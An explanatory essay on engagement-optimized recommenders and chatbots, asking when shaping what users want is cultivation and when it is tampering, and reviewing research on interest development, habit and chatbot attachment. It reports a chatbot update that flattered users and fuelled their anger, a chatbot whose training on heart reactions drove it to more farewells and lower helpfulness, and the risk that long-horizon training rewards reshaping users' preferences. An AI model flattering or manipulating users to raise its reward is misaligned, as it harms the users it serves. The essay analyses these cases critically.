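# Cultivating interests versus tampering with preferences in engagement-optimized AI

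## What engagement optimization is, and why it can change what people want

Engagement optimization means training an AI system to raise some measure of how much people use it, such as clicks, minutes watched, messages sent or return visits. Social media feeds and video apps work this way, and some chatbot developers now train partly on their users' reactions. People change while they use such systems. Somebody who opens a video app with no opinion about jazz may, a month later, have a shelf of records and a favourite drummer. The app could have developed their interest as a good music teacher would, or it could have become harder to put down. The number of minutes watched can be the same in both cases.

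### How a feed learns from its users

A recommender is a program that picks, out of a huge stock of posts or videos, the few to show a particular person next. Many begin with prediction. The social network X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the documentation from X (2026) sets out the steps. The program gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, then adds posts from the rest of the network that match the user's past activity. A neural network takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them a like, a reply, a pause to read, a block and a report. The program then weights and adds these estimates:

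score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, the system puts the highest-scoring posts in the feed. It then adds what the user does next to the history it uses for its next estimates.

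Reinforcement learning tightens the cycle. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains a recommender this way. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) puts the daily audience of the company's two main feeds at 400 million people, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the newer version turns viewing into reward. Rewarding raw watch time would favour long videos, so the engineers compare each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If the user watched a clip for at least as long as they watched 90% of those earlier videos, it scores 0.9. In each batch of training data, clips in the top quarter of scores get a reward of +1, clips on which the user pressed "dislike" get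 −1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend the +1 clips to users with similar histories, and less likely to recommend the −1 clips.

The engineers chose playing time because it is their most plentiful signal and moves with the company's main measures of success, such as total time in the app. They tested two versions of the scheme against the earlier OneRec. The first learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older software had picked. Time in the main app rose by 0.165%, while comments fell by about 5%. The second also learned from reactions to OneRec's own picks, and time in the app rose by 0.227% and comments by 6.4%. The gains in time are small for any one user, but the second version completes the feedback loop between the system's choices and people's responses.

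Kuaishou's engineers argue that feedback from real users avoids reward hacking, where a system raises its score by a route its designers never intended. They have a point, since this part of the training has no learned stand-in for the user to exploit. But real users can change, and each person's response is measured against their own viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. A policy would earn the same +1 for finding videos someone already loved as for getting them to love what the app had plenty of.

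Under this scheme each video earns its reward on its own. The optimization horizon, meaning how many future steps count when training scores an action, is roughly one. A company that cares about keeping its users has reason to want a longer one. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, wrote out the longer goal for Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images known as Pins. In simplified notation, the policy should maximize the expected value of

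R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T

where R is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time after a given recommendation, and 0 if not. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later terms. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

Training on that sum directly is hard because return visits are sparse and arrive late, and it is difficult to tell which of the many pictures a person saw brought them back. So the Pinterest team looked for same-day behaviour that predicts returning. Among users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, they compared the roughly 4% who were then active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Users who saved Pins, followed chains of related Pins or explored several subjects in depth were more likely to return. Those who skimmed across many subjects were less likely to, after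 adjusting for how much each person had seen. The analysis was correlational and the predictions were only modestly accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then built rewards around deeper activity, and engagement and retention both rose in live tests.

People with real hobbies explore a subject in depth, but Pinterest's training rewards this behavior because it tends to precede a return visit.

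### The same cycle in a chatbot

A chatbot's actions are pieces of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety as well as whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The small group of users who tried the updated model before launch seemed to like it, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of launch. The update included several other changes, so the new signal wasn't solely responsible, but OpenAI judged that it had probably amplified the shift in behaviour.

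Meta ran a cleaner test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They chose this signal partly because it correlates with users staying active. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They trained a separate model on a million past exchanges to predict hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, which differed only in how much the predicted heart counted in training.

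The moderate version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the aggressive version drew 28% more. Both were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart on a farewell and training had made farewells more frequent. These results show how literally training follows its signal, but not that anyone's wants changed, since a heart records a reaction to one message. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a change in what the user wants would matter a good deal.

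### Preferences, interests and unavoidable influence

"What people want" covers two things that need separate names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. For studying feeds, it helps to use the word broadly, for any disposition to choose or rate one thing above another, whatever its source. A person who always taps the saxophone clip before the cooking clip has a preference in this sense, even if they can't name a saxophonist.

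Psychologists use the word "interest" both for the state of being absorbed in a subject and for the lasting tendency to return to it. In *Do Individual Interests Make a Difference?*, Renninger describes interest as having two components, stored knowledge and value. On this account, every interest is an attraction, but a person can be drawn to something and value it while knowing too little about it for the attraction to count as an interest.

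Renninger's studies of nursery-school children, aged roughly three and four, found that children play differently with toys that interest them. The researchers filmed free play rather than asking the children what they liked. They counted a toy as an interest if a child returned to it repeatedly, spent more time on it than on other toys, sometimes played with it alone, and sometimes did more than handle it. Children played with these toys in a wider range of ways and kept varying what they did, whereas with other toys they tended either not to repeat an action or to repeat it unchanged. Two children interested in trains might play with them quite differently. Renninger interprets these findings to mean that a child with an interest sees more possibilities in the object and sets challenges with it.

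A view or a tap captures little of that. It records that a person chose the clip, which is at best evidence of a preference. Two people with identical viewing logs could differ greatly in what they know about the music and what they would do with it if the app were gone.

Any system that people use often will nonetheless affect both. For interests, psychologists distinguish situational interest, which the surroundings trigger and hold, from individual interest, which a person carries from one setting to another. Individual interest often grows out of situational interest through repeated engagement with a thing or exposure to it, according to *Interest and effort in learning and performance*. On the standard account, this happens in several phases. A feed supplies this repeated exposure. Hidi and Renninger (2026), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, include the design of the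 environment among the influences that first trigger interest.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which preferences guide behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and the preference follows. The setting in which people choose also affects both, as does skill, since people tend to like what they find easy. If behaviour shapes preferences, a system that changes what people do will eventually change what they want. This undercuts the common defence that persuasive design only influences what people do and leaves them free to choose otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research finding that choices most often alter preferences that were weak or uncertain to begin with, as a newcomer's preferences about a subject are.

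A company probably can't build a recommender that leaves preferences alone. Even a chronological or random feed shows people some things and leaves others out. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that any policy will have some influence, so a designer who picks a policy is also choosing how to influence people, knowingly or not. Kanwal and Tran call preventing such influence altogether "an implausible goal".

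Some influence on users' preferences is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular influence. Parents can't avoid shaping their children's tastes either, and people still tell good parenting from bad. It also doesn't mean that the influence is large or harmful. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable preference change recommenders cause in practice. Their sharper criticism is that standard engagement metrics assign no value to preference changes, good or bad. A system could entirely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged. Training over long horizons adds another concern, because changing the user can then become a way to earn more reward.

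### Three people who came to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann gives examples of three people who start out with no love of jazz and come to love it in different ways.

Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves the music, and is so bored that he dozes off. But he suspects there is something in the music he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, then his experience of the music begins to change, and eventually he loves it as his friend does.

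Elsa joins a cult that considers the love of jazz sacred. The cult uses coercive psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members appreciate jazz, and Elsa comes to appreciate it too.

Finley has no opinion or hunch about jazz. A recommender starts showing them videos about how wonderful jazz is, and Finley watches a lot of them. Within a few weeks, Finley is obsessed with jazz, regularly goes to concerts and reads books about it.

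Most people will feel they know how to judge Daniel's and Elsa's cases, and the judgment can't depend on the jazz, since both end up loving it. Finley's case is harder. Nobody drugged or threatened Finley, and concerts and books are very different from helpless scrolling. But Finley didn't go looking for jazz as Daniel did, and the system that led them to it served a purpose its makers chose. Suppose Finley's app were trained as Kuaishou's is. If a jazz clip held Finley's attention for longer than most clips of its length, it would earn a reward of +1. The app would then be more likely to show similar clips, some of those would hold Finley's attention too, and the policy would move further towards jazz. The training would never measure whether Finley was learning anything or would be glad of the change.

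Cultivation is influence that helps a person develop an interest they can pursue, judge and drop without the system. Preference tampering is influence on what a user wants that is selected because it raises the system's measured reward, without regard to the user's reasons or good. The first definition depends mostly on what Finley can do afterwards, and the second on why the system did what it did, so a single history might satisfy both as they stand. Ammann's sketch also leaves out much that seems to matter, such as whether Finley would still go to concerts if the app closed tomorrow, whether they could have turned the videos off, and whether the policy would have promoted anything else just as heavily if it had held their attention as long. The question is which facts about Finley, the system or its training would make the change cultivation, and which would make it tampering.

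## How a lasting interest develops

Finley's weeks of jazz could start an interest that lasts for decades, or they could end when the videos do. Educational psychologists have studied how a passing reaction becomes a lasting interest, mostly in classrooms, museums and science clubs. Unlike a recommender, teachers already have their pupils' time, which the timetable guarantees, and they want pupils to keep caring about the subject once attendance is optional.

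### From a first reaction to a settled interest

Hidi and Renninger described four phases in the development of interest in 2006: triggered situational interest, maintained situational interest, emerging individual interest and well-developed individual interest. They call these phases rather than stages because an interest can stall, weaken or disappear when a person lacks opportunity or support, as Renninger, Bachrach and Hidi explain in *Triggering and maintaining interest in early phases of interest development*. Strong feeling marks the early phases, and knowledge and a sense of the subject's value build up later.

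In *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning*, Renninger imagines two 17-year-olds at XLAB, a laboratory in Göttingen, Germany, where school students do experiments alongside scientists. Both are composites of real participants. One loves tinkering and keeps coming back to work out things like how a CD player uses its laser. The other is there because a biology teacher signed up the whole class, and spends the session dissecting a pig's heart.

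A triggered situational interest begins when something catches a person's attention, usually because it is new, surprising, out of place or personally relevant. The feeling needn't be pleasant. The biology student might find the heart disgusting, and Renninger thinks the disgust could start an interest because the student didn't expect to feel it. The student needs only enough knowledge to take in what they are seeing, and doesn't yet value the subject. Without support, someone in this phase does little more than look or briefly search for more information, so other people and the design of the activity have to keep them engaged. If the student's lab partner is just as disgusted and vows never to return, the interest could end that afternoon.

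An interest becomes a maintained situational interest when attention lasts through a longer episode, or fades and comes back. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, attribute the change to a growing sense that the subject matters to one's own life. A student whose relative has had a heart attack, for example, may want to understand the heart, and may then find next week's session on the lung worth attending. At this stage the student feels mostly positive about the subject and is gaining some knowledge, but still depends heavily on the setting. Project work, group work and one-to-one tutoring all help, as do repeated chances to take part and tasks of manageable difficulty. Guidance seems to help too. In the experiment behind *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, high achievement was more common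 among people given external instructions than among those left to their own goals, and the researchers suggest that such instructions support an interest in its early stages.

People in these early phases may not separate the subject from what surrounds it. Renninger observes that an early interest in science can blur into an interest in the trip leader or the rest of the group. Similarly, someone who loves a charming presenter's jazz videos might not be separating the music from the presenter, and might not realize this until the presenter starts covering cooking instead.

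In the emerging individual interest phase, a person starts returning to the subject without being prompted. Yan and colleagues describe people in this phase looking for books and expert websites, spending free time on the topic and asking their own "how" and "why" questions. They now know and care enough about the subject to pursue such questions. They need less help than before, and it can be more specific, such as a particular book or a way past a particular obstacle. The interest can still lapse, typically when something hard leaves the person frustrated or confused and nobody is around to help.

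A person with a well-developed individual interest knows more about that subject than about most others and values it more. In *Exploring interest in education* (King, 2024), Hidi gives the example of somebody interested in chess, who might give up going to the movies for a chance to play. People in this phase set their own long-term goals and keep going when the work is frustrating. They may join a club, teach others or build a career around the subject. They still benefit from other people, though encouragement no longer helps them much. The physics student at XLAB wants hard problems and knowledgeable staff, and ready-made procedures would put them off.

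Renninger adds that a disappointing lab might keep this student away from XLAB but wouldn't alone dampen their interest in physics. The student might also skip a session because it clashes with a live online discussion about building CD players. A laboratory that counted only return visits would record a loss in both cases, though the student's interest was as strong as ever. Return visits are therefore an unreliable measure of interest, since people with the best-developed interests have the most other places to pursue them.

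The phases overlap more than a numbered list suggests. A well-developed interest is a readiness to engage with something, and Yan and colleagues point out that even an expert needs a new problem or piece of news to trigger it on a given day. Hidi told King that interests also get replaced, as when a child drops dinosaurs and takes up chess.

Hidi and Renninger (2026) hold that any typically functioning person can develop an interest, because interest has physiological roots, but that genetics, personal characteristics and other people affect what will trigger it. This doesn't imply that a given person would come to love any subject after enough exposure to it. They also want teachers and parents to understand that fluctuations are normal and that interest has "a long-range linear trajectory". Two weeks without playing the guitar is therefore poor evidence that someone has lost interest in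 it.

Whether people develop an interest depends partly on the traits they already have. *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development* followed secondary-school pupils over time and found that their need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, predicted how their academic interests developed. Their interests didn't predict later need for cognition. If members of a science club or users of an app develop deep interests, that may be partly because of the kind of people who join.

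### What starts an interest and what holds it

The psychologist Paul Silvia treats interest as an emotion that depends on appraisals, the quick judgments people make about what they encounter. In his theory, people find something interesting when they judge it to be new, complex or unexpected and believe they can understand it. If it seems new but they doubt they can understand it, they are more likely to feel confused.

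This fits Daniel, who dozed through his first jazz concert. The music was unfamiliar, but he couldn't follow it. Weeks of close listening made him better able to hear what was going on, and on Silvia's account that alone could have made jazz more interesting to him, even though it was no newer.

Yan and colleagues give a similar account of curiosity, in which a person who notices a gap in their knowledge weighs the value of filling it against the effort, and feeling competent makes the effort look smaller. Renninger, Bachrach and Hidi cite a study by Palmer and colleagues in which situational interest rose when people succeeded in learning new, personally meaningful information. However, *Motivational factors in makerspaces* recounts a suggestion by the psychologists Bandura and Schunk that people need a run of successes, and the resulting confidence, before they become interested. Results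 are mixed, and some programmes raised pupils' confidence without changing their interest.

People may stay with a subject for different reasons than the ones that first attracted them. In 1993 the education researcher Mitchell studied secondary-school mathematics classes and separated features that "catch" interest from features that "hold" it. Group work, puzzles and computers triggered situational interest, while meaningfulness could make it last. Renninger and colleagues caution that an experimenter can't simply declare an activity meaningful, because whether it is meaningful depends on the student. They also object to treating "catch" and "trigger" as synonyms. In their usage, triggering an interest engages someone who may not have been engaged at all, whereas catching it redirects someone who already was. An autoplaying video would mostly catch interest in this sense when it reaches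 a person halfway through a feed.

In their own study, they analysed field notes on eight Black middle-school children from an inner city who attended an out-of-school biology workshop, and looked for moments when novelty, challenge, group work, hands-on activity and other features might have triggered interest. The children didn't all respond to the same triggers, and a child's response depended on the activity and on what the child was ready for. Eight children are too few to show how common any pattern is, but their varied responses cast doubt on the idea that a trigger works for everyone.

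The words "catch" and "hold" go back to the philosopher John Dewey. In *Interest and Effort in Education* (1913), he criticized both teachers who added amusements to dull material and teachers who relied on the pupil's willpower. He thought both groups assumed that the material had nothing to do with the child, so something else had to drive the child through it.

Dewey argued that adding an attraction to a lesson doesn't make the lesson itself more interesting. The child attends to the attraction, and the teacher hopes they will absorb some of the lesson too. Dewey contrasted the pleasure of doing something and getting better at it with the pleasure of mere stimulation. He thought a child who depends on stimulation will swing between excitement and listlessness, waiting to be stimulated again. He proposed connecting the material to something the child was already trying to do, so that learning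 it would help them do it.

### Attractions that don't belong to the subject

Psychologists have since tested part of Dewey's argument by studying "seductive details", which are interesting but irrelevant additions to teaching materials. Encyclopedia.pub traces the idea to Dewey's phrase "fictitious inducements to attention".

In the classic design, one group reads a plain text and another reads the same text with attractive but irrelevant sentences added. Both groups then write down the important information. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind by Garner and colleagues, in which 93% of the readers of the plain text reported all the main ideas, compared with 43% of the other group. The second group also tended to mix the irrelevant details in with the important points. But the text with the added sentences was nearly 40% longer,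 so some readers may have lost the main ideas because they had more to read.

Later research found smaller effects. Rey's review of 39 studies found that seductive details lowered memory for the material by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) and the ability to apply it to new problems by 0.48. But only 11 of the studies supported the effect, while 13 gave mixed results and 15 didn't support it. A meta-analysis presented in April 2026, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, pooled 177 results from 50 studies and put the overall harm at 0.16 standard deviations. It attributes the harm mainly to the extra mental effort that irrelevant material demands.

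Tislar and Steelman tried to remove the confounds by giving 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics in which the interesting and dull details were matched for word count and reading level. The interesting details harmed recall only among students who had also received learning objectives, which should have helped them ignore irrelevant material. This unexpected result suggests that the effect depends on conditions nobody has fully identified. In another study they cite, such details did harm only when students hadn't learned that they were irrelevant.

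Most of this research measures what people remember and can use soon after a lesson, not whether they will pick up a book on plate tectonics next month. A 2014 experiment by Magner and colleagues, which Renninger, Bachrach and Hidi describe, comes closer to measuring lasting interest. Decorative illustrations triggered situational interest but didn't maintain it, and they disrupted learning for students whose interest was less developed. Teachers would most want to interest these students, who are also the most likely to get decorated materials.

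So the evidence gives Dewey moderate support. Attractions unrelated to the subject can hold people's attention and still leave them slightly worse at it, but the effect is small on average and sometimes absent. This doesn't mean that triggers are bad. Every account of interest in this literature begins with something like them, and a trigger can be part of the subject, as the disgusting pig's heart is in a biology lesson about the heart.

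### How far the evidence supports the four phases

Rotgans and Schmidt (2017), in *Interest Development*, complain that almost every paper on interest refers to the four-phase model but few have tested it. They think this is partly because the model is too vague to test. It has no mechanism for when situational interest will start and no definition of "maintaining" it. It also doesn't specify how long each phase lasts or how one turns into the next, so the move from situational to individual interest could take weeks or years, and could be gradual or sudden. They also doubt that anyone can reliably tell an emerging individual interest from a well-developed one, and mention an earlier version of the model, by Krapp, with only three phases.

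Renninger had already conceded some of this in her paper on informal science learning. She wrote that researchers know little about the conditions that move people between phases of interest, and that nobody knows how many triggers it takes, though probably several.

Earlier studies had tested parts of the sequence. In a long-term study of an introductory psychology course, Harackiewicz and colleagues found that situational interest at the start predicted situational interest during the course, which predicted whether students took more psychology and majored in it. Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues found that interest early in a course predicted individual interest at the end, but they found no significant link from maintained situational interest to individual interest, although the four-phase account predicts one. Both studies were correlational, and Rotgans and Schmidt argue that neither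 could show how one person's interest grows.

Rotgans and Schmidt think that situational interest is a need for knowledge, which rises when people realize that they don't know something they need to know and falls once they have learned it. *Behind the times* describes how they repeatedly asked students about their interest during a session built around a problem. Interest went up when the students first met the problem and went down as they learned more about it. If their theory is right, a teacher can't maintain situational interest and can only arouse it again with a new problem. Individual interest would then have to grow out of the repetition.

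They tested this idea on 187 pupils in Singapore, aged about ten, who spent four weeks studying the properties of light. Each week began with a problem. In the first, a group of friends about to enter a dark cave argue over whether they need a torch or whether their eyes will adjust. The pupils wrote down what they didn't know and then looked for answers in texts and online. Questionnaires measured their situational interest just before and just after they saw each problem, and the rise was their "arousal". A separate questionnaire at the start of each week measured their individual interest in science on a scale from 1 to 5.

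Rotgans and Schmidt then fitted a growth model, which in simplified form is:

interest in week t = starting level + slope × t

slope = a + b × average arousal

Here t runs from 0 to 3, and each pupil has their own starting level and slope. A positive b means that individual interest grew faster in pupils whose interest the problems aroused more. Individual interest rose by about 0.09 points a week on average, and b was 0.10, which is positive, as Hidi and Renninger's model predicts.

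This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the average arousal includes the later weeks, so some of the arousal came after the growth it is supposed to explain. It is also odd that the text gives a positive relation between arousal and pupils' starting interest, when the raw correlations between arousal and individual interest are negative in all four weeks, at around −0.2 in the first two and −0.1 in the last two. Those correlations would fit with the pupils who reacted most having started out less interested and partly caught up. If so, some of the growth could be the ordinary drift of low scores towards the average.

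In the second study, Rotgans and Schmidt randomly assigned two of four classes, with 129 pupils in all, to get the problems. In the other two classes, which served as a comparison group, the teacher gave the same information directly, explaining for example that the pupils would find out why they need a light source to see in a cave. Average interest rose from 3.39 to 3.51 in the classes with problems and fell from 3.05 to 2.92 in the classes without. In the problem classes, interest again grew faster among pupils with more arousal (b = 0.18).

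The contrast weakly supports the theory. The changes are small, and with only two classes on each side, a good or bad month in one classroom could explain much of the difference. The groups also started about a third of a point apart. Pupils given problems set their own learning goals and the others didn't, so choosing what to find out may explain part of the difference, as Rotgans and Schmidt acknowledge. The slight decline without problems isn't surprising, since interest in school subjects commonly falls as children get older, according to *Trajectories of subject-interests development and influence factors in higher education*.

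There is therefore some experimental evidence that repeated situational interest can contribute to individual interest, but it covers only four weeks, one subject and one age group. The distinction between situational and individual interest is well established, but the idea that people pass through exactly four phases is more a useful description than a tested theory. Nobody has followed enough people for long enough to say how often a triggered interest reaches the last phase. The changes the model describes matter more than the exact number of phases for judging what an app has done to somebody.

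### Marks of a developing interest

Other people can observe several of those changes. The changes indicate how far an interest has developed but not how it came about, so Elsa, whom the cult taught to love jazz, could in principle show all of them.

The simplest sign of a developing interest is that someone returns to the subject without being prompted by an assignment, a notification or a friend. It's also the easiest sign to misread, because people also return out of habit. What they do when they return helps distinguish the two. Renninger's nursery-school children varied their play with the toys that interested them, and somebody with a growing interest in jazz might look up the drummer or compare two recordings of the same tune.

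Another sign of a developing interest is asking questions that nobody assigned. One girl in the biology workshop wasn't convinced that every seed has a baby plant inside it, so she decided, without any suggestion from the staff, to soak more kinds of seeds and look inside them the next day. In a gardening project for city teenagers that Renninger describes, a boy named Will asked what flies were good for, and each answer taught him enough to ask another question. When a gardener told him that flies help break down old plants, he asked what they eat. After hearing about maggots in compost, he asked if the group would be making compost.

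Growth in knowledge is easier to test, provided the test covers the right subject. Amateur birdwatchers who collected data for the Cornell Laboratory of Ornithology showed no gains in their attitudes to science or understanding of it. But they did learn more about the biology of birds that nest in cavities, and when the scientists' procedure for collecting data didn't work, the birdwatchers used what they knew to revise it. They were interested in birds, so a survey about science in general would have missed most of what they had learned.

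Persistence matters most when the subject becomes difficult. Many of the workshop children were visibly frustrated when they had to work out how to change one condition at a time in a seed experiment. The girl who had wondered about baby plants eventually got a question about it right and shared a high-five with an assistant. When another child came over, the girl told her to go away so that she could remember it. Someone who gives up when the subject gets difficult may still have an interest, but it's probably an early one that needs more help.

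For judging apps, the most relevant sign of a lasting interest is that people pursue the subject in other settings. By the end of the first four weeks in Singapore, pupils agreed more strongly that they read a lot about science outside school. Their wish for a career in science hadn't changed, which is unsurprising after a month of lessons on light. Finley's concerts and books are also evidence of an interest pursued in other settings, but they would be stronger evidence if Finley had found some of them without the app's help.

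## Why heavy use can mean interest, habit or compulsion

Suppose two people each watch ninety minutes of jazz videos a day. One is learning to follow the chord changes and would happily go to a concert instead. The other opens the app on the bus without thinking, remembers little of what they watched, and is annoyed afterwards about the lost time. Similar amounts of chatbot use can likewise go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or reliance on the chatbot to manage one's emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*.

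### Liking, wanting and habit

Liking is the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting is the urge to seek it again. People mostly want what they like, so it took laboratory work to separate the two. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes that work. In the 1980s, most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Experimenters can measure liking in rats because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions stopped eating and seeking rewards of any kind. But when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever, which showed that they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

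According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to anything associated with the drug, so a familiar street corner can set off a strong urge months or years after they quit. They come to want the drug more without liking it more. The theory requires only that wanting and liking diverge, although critics have taken it to require that liking falls. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. A heavy user who enjoys an app could therefore still have a problem with it.

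People also aren't always aware of what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were pressing the buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Heavy use can also be a habit, which in the oldest sense of the word is an action that a setting triggers automatically, especially when a person's attention is elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge quote a man who was telling a visitor how well eating an apple kept him from smoking, until the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Neal, Wood and colleagues, in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), gave cinemagoers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. When they had to use their other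 hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn, because the awkwardness interrupted the routine and their dislike again affected how much they ate.

Interrupting a compulsion doesn't work as well. People with addictions find new ways to raise money and new people to buy from, which takes planning that an automatic routine can't provide. Robinson and Berridge call this a motivational compulsion and compare it to a starving person's desire for food. Someone can resist the urge many times and still give in eventually, because it distorts their choices rather than overriding them. Resourcefulness is therefore a fair sign that someone isn't acting out of habit, but it doesn't distinguish compulsion from interest, since a jazz lover can be just as resourceful about getting tickets.

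It isn't clear how much of this applies to apps. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs, and they extend it to gambling and other behaviours only for some people, who may be especially vulnerable. They estimate that even among people who try heroin, 25 to 40% become addicted. Rats were more attracted to a signal that food followed half the time than to one that food always followed. A feed is similarly unpredictable, because it mixes good videos with dull ones. But rats responding to food signals are very different from people using phones, so this finding is a reason to look for the effect in people rather than evidence of it.

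### A month with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence on liking and wanting in AI users comes from two randomized trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers altered an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, simulated emotions, confided in the user and claimed to have had its own experiences.

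In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or government policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

After each conversation in the main trial, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. At least half of that change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions, and the rest came from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful.

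Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose in every group. It was about 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking chatbots, and rose slightly faster with them. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Those who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

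A month of this had no measurable effect on people's mental health or social lives. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, covering depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and another for social health, covering loneliness and social connection. The friendly and reserved versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the first and 0.04 on the second. The trial was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. But some people could still have been affected, and heavier use could have effects that four weeks of short chats didn't show. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found both effects. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a trial in which the effects seemed to depend on how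 people used the chatbot, with signs of more loneliness and reliance among heavy or emotionally expressive users.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a divergence between wanting and liking. But their main measure of wanting was sadness at parting, which is closer to withdrawal than to wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. People are also sad when a good holiday ends. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Participants' stated intention to seek AI companionship fits Robinson and Berridge's sense of wanting better. At the end, participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. But the schedule fixed how much everybody used the chatbots, so the trial couldn't show whether those who wanted more would have used more.

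The researchers also grouped participants by how their own liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without becoming more attached. The remaining 23% became more attached while liking it less, a profile the researchers say shows signs of dependency forming.

The 23% includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of relationship-seeking chatbots. The researchers estimate that one more person would fall into this group for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. Sorting people by the direction of two trends is also bound to include some whose scores changed only slightly, so "dependency" seems a strong word for this group.

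Impram, Szabo and colleagues are more sceptical about such words in general. Their 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, compared twelve studies of robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions of attachment and addiction. A person who is attached to somebody wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress at being apart. Addiction involves losing control over an activity, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm. The studies showed that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but didn't establish attachment or addiction.

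The review isn't exhaustive, the logs of its first database search were lost, and a lack of proof doesn't mean that nobody is addicted. But its definitions help in interpreting Kirk's trials, which measured distress at separation and whether people wanted to discuss their problems with the chatbot between sessions. Participants couldn't show a loss of control because they chatted for ten minutes at a time on a fixed schedule. Other reviews find similar gaps. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*. Some questionnaires on "AI dependence" may also confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, such as being unable to finish work without a chatbot, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

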